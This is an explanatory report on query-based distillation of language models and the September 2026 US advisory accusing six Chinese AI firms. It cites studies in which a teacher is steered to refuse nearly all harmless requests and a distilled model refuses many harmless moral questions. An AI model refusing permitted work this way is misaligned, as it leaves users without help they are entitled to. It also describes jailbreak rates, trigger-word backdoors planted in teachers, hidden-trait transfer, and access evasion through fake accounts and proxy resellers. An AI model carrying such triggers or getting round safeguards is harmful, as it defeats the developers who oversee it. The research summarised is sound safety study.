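# Query-based distillation and the September 2026 US accusations against six Chinese AI firms

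## How a model is trained on another model's answers

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of training their AI models on answers they took in bulk from American models. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that the firms have made millions of requests to models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

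In query-based distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), saves the replies, and trains another model (the student) to write replies like them. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine what it writes. The agencies object to collecting replies covertly, on a very large scale and against the providers' terms of use. They call distillation itself "legitimate and useful", and Reuters reporters point out in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) that it is not illegal and is common outside China too.

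### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

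The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and keeps adjusting the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The resulting model has learned a lot about language and the world, but it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been through pretraining. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then added text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. It was continuing a document, because nothing in its training had yet favoured answering the question and stopping.

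Later training fixes this. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a simple rule, such as one that checks the final answer to a sum. When no rule works, developers use a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a numerical score.

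*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the accused firm DeepSeek-AI described its best-known model, gives a clear example of reinforcement learning. The developers had a pretrained model write 16 attempts at each question and rewarded correct final answers, with a minor formatting requirement. They did not score the reasoning. During training, the model's average score on the AIME, a 2024 mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, with hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before each answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

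Outside customers reach a company's models through an API, the interface through which software sends requests and pays for the replies. A request and its reply make up one exchange. The customer receives text, while the provider keeps the weights and usually the token probabilities. Many providers also hide the reasoning trace or replace it with a summary. Researchers call distillation black-box when the student's developer has only the teacher's text, and white-box when the developer can read the teacher's probabilities or internal states. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out this distinction. White-box distillation is older, and black-box distillation is easiest to understand as an approximation of it.

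### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*KDFP* (2026), a paper on the theory of distillation, traces the technique to 2006 work by Bucila and colleagues, who had a large model generate synthetic data and trained a small classifier on it. Most later work builds on the form described by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress what a big model, or a committee of models, had learned into a smaller model, because the original may be accurate but too expensive to run for millions of users.

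Their main observation was that a model's probabilities for *wrong* answers are informative. Given a photograph of a BMW, an image classifier may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times the one it assigns to "carrot". The label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information. A student that learns to match all the probabilities also learns which categories the teacher treats as similar, and often needs far fewer examples.

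For a language model, write q(k) for the teacher's probability that token k comes next, and p(k) for the student's. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

token-level loss = − Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over every token k in the vocabulary.

This quantity is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, and it is smallest when p equals q. Ordinary training on human text is a special case in which q assigns probability 1 to the token that came next in the text.

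Hinton and colleagues added a setting called the temperature, T. A network computes a raw score, or logit, z(k) for each option, then turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(z(k)/T). At T = 1, a confident teacher may give the wrong answers probabilities so small that they hardly affect the loss. Raising T flattens the distribution, so the wrong answers have more effect. At T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses T = 1 afterwards. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained alone and 74 when trained with this method, compared with 67 for its teacher.

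All of this needs the teacher's logits or probabilities, and an API customer normally has neither.

### Learning from text alone

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, moved the idea from single tokens to whole outputs. They were working on machine translation, where the input is a sentence s and the output a sequence of tokens t. A model's probability for the whole sequence is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. Their loss has the same shape as before:

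sequence-level loss = − Σ q(t | s) log p(t | s), summed over every possible output t.

No computer can carry out that sum, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush therefore replaced it with a single term. They ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept one translation of each (approximately the most probable one, found with a search procedure), and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. The loss becomes −log p(ŷ | s), where ŷ is the saved translation. This is supervised fine-tuning on text from the teacher. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, calls this the dominant approach in the black-box setting.

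In the German–English experiments, the student learned well from the chosen translation, even though it carried, on average, about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. In a footnote, Kim and Rush mention an alternative that is more useful here. The sum that cannot be computed directly is, by definition, the average of −log p(t | s) over outputs drawn at random from the teacher, so one can estimate it by drawing some outputs and averaging their values.

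A small example shows why this works. Suppose the text so far is "The parcel arrived on", and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Student's loss if this token is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| Friday | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The last column is the negative natural logarithm of the student's probability. A developer who could see both columns of probabilities would measure the gap between the models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two agree exactly:

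0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085 nats.

(A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) Now hide the teacher's column. The developer sees only the tokens that the teacher writes, and for each one looks up the student's loss. Over many draws "Monday" turns up 70% of the time, "time" 20% and "Friday" 10%, so the average loss settles at

0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 ≈ 0.887 nats.

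This loss is much larger than the divergence of 0.085 because the teacher's choices are partly random, and even a perfect copy could not predict every draw. The teacher's entropy measures that randomness, and here it is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.802. Adding the divergence gives 0.887 again. The average loss on sampled tokens always equals the divergence plus the teacher's entropy. Since the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, any adjustment that lowers the average loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. Training on the teacher's words therefore brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, even though the developer never sees the teacher's probabilities.

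The same is true of each update to the weights. If the teacher's probabilities were available, training would raise the student's score for "Monday" in proportion to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and lower the other two by 0.1 each. Updates based on a single drawn token vary far more. If the draw is "Friday", training raises "Friday" by 0.8 and lowers "Monday" by 0.5, which is the wrong direction for both. But the average of the three possible updates, weighted by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is exactly +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1.

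Enough sampled text can therefore replace the hidden probabilities, so hiding them increases the amount of data distillation needs but does not prevent it. In the example, an average over 100 draws would typically miss 0.887 by about 0.03, which is a large error compared with a divergence of 0.085. Over 10,000 draws, the typical error falls to about 0.003.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, tested this on real language models. They used a teacher with 3 billion weights and a student with 300 million, drew tokens at random from the teacher's distribution at each position in the text, and trained the student on how often each token came up. With about 12 different tokens per position, the student reached a loss of 2.75, the same as a student trained on the teacher's full distribution, while one trained on the plain text reached 2.81. They also proved that training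 on random draws adjusts the student's scores, on average, just as training on the full distribution would. A student trained on only the teacher's exact probabilities for the 12 most likely tokens reached 2.87, which was worse than no distillation. Cutting off the unlikely tokens skews the target in the same direction every time, whereas errors from random draws cancel out.

The match with API use is imperfect. Anshumann and colleagues could sample repeatedly at the same position, but a saved answer contains only one sampled token per position, so a student trained on saved answers has to average over many similar passages. Some teachers also generate text at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so the student learns a sharpened version of the teacher. The mathematics describes only what training moves the student toward, and a student much smaller than its teacher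 typically cannot match it exactly, as Hinton and colleagues observed.

### The stages in practice

A student model will resemble its teacher mainly on the sort of prompt it trained on, so a developer starts a distillation project by choosing the skills it wants and writing or gathering prompts for them. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes an approximation of one such prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. On its own, the prompt would look like any customer's request. Anthropic says it recognized the distillation because variations on the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

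Collecting the answers is the simplest part. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), a small academic experiment, sent every prompt to the teacher, capped the length of the replies, and kept 4,000 pairs of prompt and answer for training. The student received only these pairs, not the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data. The developer pays for each answer once and can then use it in any number of training runs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is what attracts Chinese teams short of computing power, according to AsiaOne.

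Teacher models make mistakes, so the developer next filters their answers. Math answers can be checked automatically against known results, and code can be run against tests. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) started with 1,373 training problems and had the teacher try each one four times. The teacher solved about 92% of them at least once, and it retried the rest in rounds of up to 64 attempts. The paper then kept one correct answer per problem, picked at random, and dropped the ten problems that the teacher never solved, which left 1,363 examples.

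When the developer filters out the teacher's failed attempts, the student learns to imitate only the successful ones. A problem that the teacher solves once in twenty tries supplies as good an example as one it solves every time, provided the developer can recognise the success. A student could therefore, in principle, become more reliable than its teacher on tasks with checkable answers. However, filtering by final answer also lets through faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

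The developer then fine-tunes the student, normally a model that has already been pretrained, on the saved answers, using the loss given above. To save computing power, the researchers in the 4,000-answer experiment froze the student's original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, a common shortcut called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The data set can be small. Reuters reporters found a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Such a data set is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, and the student had most of its abilities before fine-tuning.

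Finally, the developer tests the student on prompts held back from training. It can compare the student's answers with the teacher's, before and after fine-tuning, or run the student on a standard benchmark. If a skill is still weak, the developer can write more prompts for it and repeat the process.

An exchange is more useful for training when it includes a reasoning trace. The final answer to a hard problem may be a single number, and a student model learns very little by memorising it. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, each a training target, and shows which steps to try and when to go back and check. This is why providers have begun to hide traces, and why the accusations emphasise attempts to extract them.

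### Answers, tasks and grades

Besides writing answers for the student to copy, a teacher model can write tasks for the student to practise on through reinforcement learning, or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic alleges that Chinese firms used Claude in all these ways.

Good practice tasks are hard to find because they must be difficult for the student but not hopeless, and the student needs new ones as it improves. In the scheme behind DeepSeek's R1, the student attempts each task 16 times, and training weights each attempt by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the scores are the same and the student learns nothing from the task. A strong teacher can write tens of thousands of suitable tasks, along with tests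 to check the solutions. The student then works out its own solutions, so the training data need not include any of the teacher's.

A capable model can grade answers that no automatic test can check, such as essays or advice, by picking the better of two versions or marking one against a list of criteria. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek did this with its own model, DeepSeek-V3. The developers had V3 judge each pair of answers four times, shuffling the order so that position would not affect the result, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. They trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 such pairs, then used it to score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer that sends similar comparisons to a rival's model is in effect using that model as the reward model.

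A copied answer gives the student thousands of tokens to imitate. A grade may be only a single number, but it applies to the student's own attempt, including the mistakes that student tends to make. Copying also moves the student towards the teacher's level, while practice on tasks with a reliable check can take it past that level, because the reward depends on being right rather than on resembling the teacher. When the teacher does the grading, the student can improve roughly as far as the teacher can tell better answers from worse ones.

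Some techniques fall between these categories. *SODA* describes generative adversarial distillation, in which one model learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's while the student trains by reinforcement learning to raise its own score. The teacher's answers serve as a standard to measure the student against. One project can also combine several uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, had Claude write tasks, supply solutions, filter training data and judge the output of other models. A count of exchanges does not distinguish between these uses, so it is a poor guide to how much the student learned.

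### Stolen weights and a company's own models

Someone who copies a model's weights can get the same answers as the original on any prompt, including the hidden reasoning, without any training. A distiller gets only a different model that resembles the teacher on the kinds of prompt the developer sent, and needs a pretrained student and the chips to train it. Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from any particular set of weights. Querying a model samples that mapping at chosen points without copying the weights.

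The distillation that the agencies describe in the September advisory requires only access to the teacher model and somewhere to store its replies, not an insider or a break-in at the company that owns it. Theft by insiders is a separate worry for the US government. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

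Companies also routinely distil their own models. Anthropic acknowledges that the leading developers do this to make smaller and cheaper versions for their customers, and DeepSeek has published several small models that it distilled from R1. Distillation is easier for a model's owner than for an outsider because the owner can read the full probabilities and the unabridged reasoning. The owner also doesn't need permission, which a competitor usually does. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's bar training such models without its consent, AsiaOne reports. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

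## What published experiments show such training can transfer

DeepSeek, one of the accused firms, ran the best-known open test of how much a model can learn from another model's answers. In January 2025 it released six smaller models trained on the output of its own R1 model, and published their scores next to those of a similar model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The test measures what the smaller models learned from R1, so it isn't affected by whether R1's own training drew on American models, as critics allege.

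### From R1 to smaller models

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a training set of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems. An intermediate version of R1 generated several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones that were readable and didn't mix languages. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from the training data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of all the examples and more than 90% of the tokens.

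The students were four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek trained them on this data with two or three passes of supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 2024 AIME (30 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 science questions at PhD level) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
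|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

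The larger Qwen student, with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as R1, came within eight points of its teacher on the AIME. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME but far lower on science and programming, so its AIME score did not show that it had become a strong model in general. It had started as a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and nearly half of its new training examples were mathematical.

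DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made over five million attempts. It still scored 25.6 points lower than the distilled version on the AIME and 17 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers got longer but tended to be repetitive.

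For a developer with limited computing power, this is a strong argument for distillation. DeepSeek estimates that producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost $10,000 at rental prices, while the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, took 101,000 GPU hours. But the student models needed so little computing only because DeepSeek had already trained the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

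### A thousand examples

A few weeks after R1 came out, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed a large improvement from about one eight-hundredth as many examples. The teacher was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, accessed through its API, and the student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's assistant-trained version of the same Qwen model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning traces and answers took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the AIME and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. When the researchers also made the model keep working each time it would have stopped, its AIME score reached 56.7%, close to the 60.0% they measured for Gemini.

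Muennighoff and colleagues chose the thousand examples from a pool of 59,029 questions with answers they had collected from Gemini. They removed questions that two Qwen models could already solve, then picked from many subjects and favoured long traces. Training on a random thousand from the same pool gave an AIME score of only 36.7%, and a thousand spread evenly across subjects gave 26.7%, no better than the untrained student. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one more correct answer on the 30-problem test than the chosen thousand produced, but took more than fifty times as much computing.

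Muennighoff and colleagues list other models of the same size for comparison, and these give a rough idea of how much the teacher and the number of examples contribute.

| Student (32 billion weights) | Teacher and its AIME score | Examples | Student's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without forced extra work | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 60.0 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 50.0 | 17,000 | 43.3 |
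| Bespoke-32B | R1, 79.8 | 17,000 | 63.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1, 79.8 | 800,000 | 72.6 |

Every student scored below its teacher. With 17,000 examples each, the student trained on examples from R1 beat the one trained on examples from QwQ by 20 points. Using 47 times as many examples from R1 added only about nine more points. The projects chose their questions differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the benefit of extra examples shrinks quickly and that a better teacher helps a lot.

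Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a thousand examples were enough because Qwen's pretraining data, which ran to trillions of tokens, already included large amounts of reasoning, so fine-tuning only activated an ability the model already had. This explanation fits well with the fact that they did not filter the examples for correctness, and by their own grading only 53.6% of the answers were right. So many wrong answers should have badly hurt a student model that was learning mathematics from the examples, but a student could learn to work at length, check its work and try another approach even from a failed attempt.

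The student's size matters too. *Z1* (2025) lists a model with 7 billion weights trained on a thousand traces from R1. It scored 79.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 31.8% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's own student of that size, trained on 800 times as much data, scored 92.8% and 49.1%. A small number of examples seems to help a student much more if it is already strong.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have included traces from earlier reasoning models, in which case some of the apparent activation would be older distillation. DeepSeek tested a related concern by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, the first such reasoning model. After this training, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. So a model can develop this kind of reasoning without training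 on another model's traces, though 22.3% is well below the distilled students' scores.

### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

The best-known study of the subject, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), reached a discouraging conclusion. The researchers trained GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The results looked excellent at first. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

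Tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving gave a different result. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before training on the conversations and 15 afterwards. The model had learned ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the trained model also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training and close to the 83% rate at which ChatGPT itself used a list again. The trained model's answers were confident and well organised, but some were completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, and that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

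In the same 2023 study, training on ChatGPT's outputs did transfer a particular skill. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA 13B on those instead. Its score rose from 20 to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT's 31.

The later results are closer to that targeted experiment than to the broad one. DeepSeek trained and tested its students mostly on mathematics and code. Its students were also better, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84% of MATH-500 before any distillation. The examples were richer, each containing thousands of tokens of working, and DeepSeek's full set was nearly thirty times the size of the largest in the 2023 study. DeepSeek could also check most answers automatically and remove bad examples before training. This last difference may matter least, given that *s1* did well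 with almost half its answers wrong. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is uncertain. The 2023 finding that the base model is important has held up, but the belief that fine-tuning on a stronger model's output adds little besides style has not, at least for reasoning.

### Agent work and feedback on the student's own attempts

DeepSeek's examples were nearly all single questions with single answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this may limit the model in longer conversations. But much of what the American companies say their rivals wanted was agent work, in which a model uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser over many steps. Models learn this from agent trajectories, which are full records of a model's actions and their results. The scores above are little evidence of how well a student model learns from trajectories.

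Copying may be harder here because a student that imitates successful trajectories sees mostly situations that a competent teacher gets into. If the student makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it has a 37% chance of getting through a 100-step task without one. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation that its training data never covered.

On-policy distillation is meant to avoid this problem by having the student write its own attempts and the teacher correct them. The teacher's feedback is usually the probability it assigns to each token the student wrote. An API customer would have to use cruder feedback, such as grades.

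*SafeSteer* (2026) applied on-policy distillation to safety training. The researchers steered a teacher so strongly towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. Students trained from four different base models learned the intended safety behaviour, and none refused harmless requests excessively. Plain copying of the teacher's answers would have taught a student to refuse almost everything. The experiment shows that a student can learn one trait from a teacher without learning a closely related one. It tested only refusals, so it gives no direct evidence about long agent tasks.

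### Anthropic's unpublished experiments

Anthropic makes the strongest statement about agent skills. In its September 2026 report, it says its own distillation experiments produced "significant uplift" in agent work and tool use, coding and data analysis, and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the alleged campaigns collected. It also reports finding that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities, including in biology and cyberattacks, even when the exchanges hardly touch on those subjects.

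Anthropic does not name the student model or the tests, or give the model's size, the number of exchanges, or any score from before or after training. It may have good reason to keep the details of biology tests private, but that reason would not apply to a coding score. Anthropic is also the company making the accusations, and it has a commercial interest in how governments respond to them.

The claim about quantity is plausible, partly because it is so vague. The campaigns in the same report range from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, which is fewer than most of those totals, and *s1* used 1,000, which is fewer than all of them. But neither experiment used a student model anywhere near the current frontier. Raising a weak model's AIME score by 23 points is much easier than improving a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning.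 Anthropic does not say which kind of student it used.

The open results also give some support to the claim about dangerous subjects. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's examples fell under its heading for science and related subjects, yet the distilled 32-billion-weight Qwen scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.0% for Alibaba's assistant version of the same model. The student probably learned little new biology or chemistry from so few examples. More likely, it became better at reasoning with what it already knew, and it would presumably also reason better with hazardous knowledge it had absorbed in pretraining.

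But GPQA consists of harmless exam questions, so a gain on it is weak evidence about help with a weapon. Anthropic reports no comparison with a student that became equally good at reasoning some other way, such as through its own reinforcement learning. If that student were just as dangerous as the distilled one, the added risk would come from better reasoning in general, and distillation would matter because it makes better reasoning cheap. If the distilled student were more dangerous, something more specific would be passing from the teacher.

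### Refusals and other safeguards

Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled from it. This is true of some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and replies and bans on suspicious accounts, because they are not in the text a student model learns from. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an idea of how much a filter can contribute. In DeepSeek's safety tests on 1,120 questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time on its own and 8.5% of the time with DeepSeek's filter on. When the testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to overcome a model's safety training, the rates were 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it.

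Other safeguards are in the weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. It is less clear whether a student model also learns to refuse them. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models test whether the student kept the teacher's abilities but leave out safety behaviour.

The 2023 imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues is evidence that safeguards can transfer. Student models trained on more ChatGPT conversations produced less toxic text because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. The conversations came from ordinary users and included refusals that the models could copy.

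Studies of newer models have mixed results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a model distilled from a reasoning teacher with an ordinary assistant model. The distilled model protected private information better, leaking it 49.7% of the time under one kind of attack, compared with 96.5% for the assistant. But it was more prone to stereotypes, at 10.5% against 4.9% on ordinary prompts, and it refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the assistant refused almost none. It declined only 8% of questions about events after its training data ended, though declining would often have been right.

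In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers tried to transfer safety to student models by training them on safe refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, which jailbreaks defeated only 3.1% of the time. The students became easier to jailbreak, and their reasoning got worse. The researchers suggest that the students magnified small weaknesses in o1-mini, forgot some of their earlier safety training, and copied the wording of refusals without the reasoning behind them. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

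The last of them does fit an observation about models distilled from R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the distilled Llama 8B mostly decided whether to refuse in the first sentence of its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision developed gradually over the whole trace. The researchers think distillation may be part of the reason, since a student that imitates traces can learn to write what looks like deliberation without it having much effect on what the student decides.

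A developer could try to repair a distilled model with a separate round of safety training, but the source of the examples matters. *ThinkSafe* (2026) had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1, write safety examples for each other. Training on the other model's examples somewhat reduced the models' reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* proposes having each model write its own examples instead.

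### Hidden traits

A student might also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines it. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then has it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except numbers. A second copy of the original model trains on the remaining replies, without seeing the instruction about cats. After training, it is more likely to choose a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

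If such an effect were common, a company that trained on Claude's code could end up with some of Claude's values or faults, and no inspection of the data would reveal it. But the teacher and student must share a base model, as *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) notes in its account of Cloud's work. The usual explanation is that two copies of a model have the same accidental links, such as between certain numbers and cats, so a student trained on the numbers also picks up what the teacher links to them. A model with different pretraining has different links. The accused firms pretrain their own models, so a student of Claude would not normally meet the condition.

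Even between copies, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number sequences each, using LoRA, and varied the number of added weights. The preference for cats transferred most strongly with fairly few added weights and the preference for eagles with more, and both disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9% without them, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

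Mansurov and colleagues tested two other hidden properties. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers on questions from GPQA, had them write number sequences or answer unrelated everyday requests, and trained students on that text. The students' average score on GPQA Diamond rose from 26.3% to 29.4% with the numbers and to 31.1% with the everyday answers. However, part of the gain had nothing to do with GPQA. For the smallest Qwen student, number sequences from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA raised the score by two points, compared with three and a half from the teacher that had, a difference of three questions out of 198. With everyday answers, the difference between the two teachers was five points, which is more convincing. This student was smaller than its teacher, so it could not have been a copy of it, which suggests that Cloud's condition may not apply to every kind of hidden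 property.

The other property was a planted refusal. The teachers learned to reply with a fixed refusal sentence whenever a prompt contained certain trigger words, and did so at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the text of the teachers' replies to everyday requests refused between 0% and 3% of prompts containing the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for the same requests refused between 19% and 85.5%, even though their training data contained no examples of the planted refusal.

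A likely reason for the size of this gap is that the planted rule changed the teacher's probabilities only very slightly on prompts without the trigger. Exact probabilities reveal such a small change immediately. Sampled answers can reveal it too, but it would take an enormous number of them to distinguish it from chance.

Ordinary refusals also depend on the prompt, because a model refuses mainly when asked for something it has learned to decline. A developer that collects only coding and agent tasks will gather few refusals, so its student will have little chance to learn them, even if the teacher reliably refuses dangerous requests. The developer could add dangerous requests and collect the teacher's refusals, but the experiment with o1-mini suggests that training a student to copy them is an unreliable way to make it safe.

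## What the US agencies alleged on 8 September 2026

The agencies made their accusations in cybersecurity advisory AA26-251A, a format they normally use to warn organisations about hackers. The NSA's public list, *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, includes it alongside warnings about ransomware, Russian phishing and Iranian attacks on industrial equipment. The agencies urge American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, quietly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they find.

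### The main claims

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the six firms have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. The figure combines all the firms and all the American providers. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4.3 billion tokens to distil R1 into its smaller models. The alleged total is therefore large enough to matter a great deal in fine-tuning, though small for pretraining.

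The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of how these firms develop models. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is a weak argument because a firm could collect answers on a huge scale and still owe most of its model's ability to pretraining or its own reinforcement learning. To show that distillation is the core, the agencies would need to compare it with the rest of each firm's work. They come closest when they call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But they offer no independent estimate of that cost, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out.

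The agencies allege that the firms broke the American companies' terms of use by gaining access through means including false accounts, cloud platforms and other intermediaries, and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. The firms also allegedly used proxy resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations". These services resell access to a model and hide who the real user is. The agencies also allege that the firms tried to extract reasoning that the providers hide.

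The agencies write that all of this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction, because a government can know about a campaign without giving orders, picking targets or providing resources. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction and only infer awareness. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further and describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing, but the agencies' summary does not mention encouragement.

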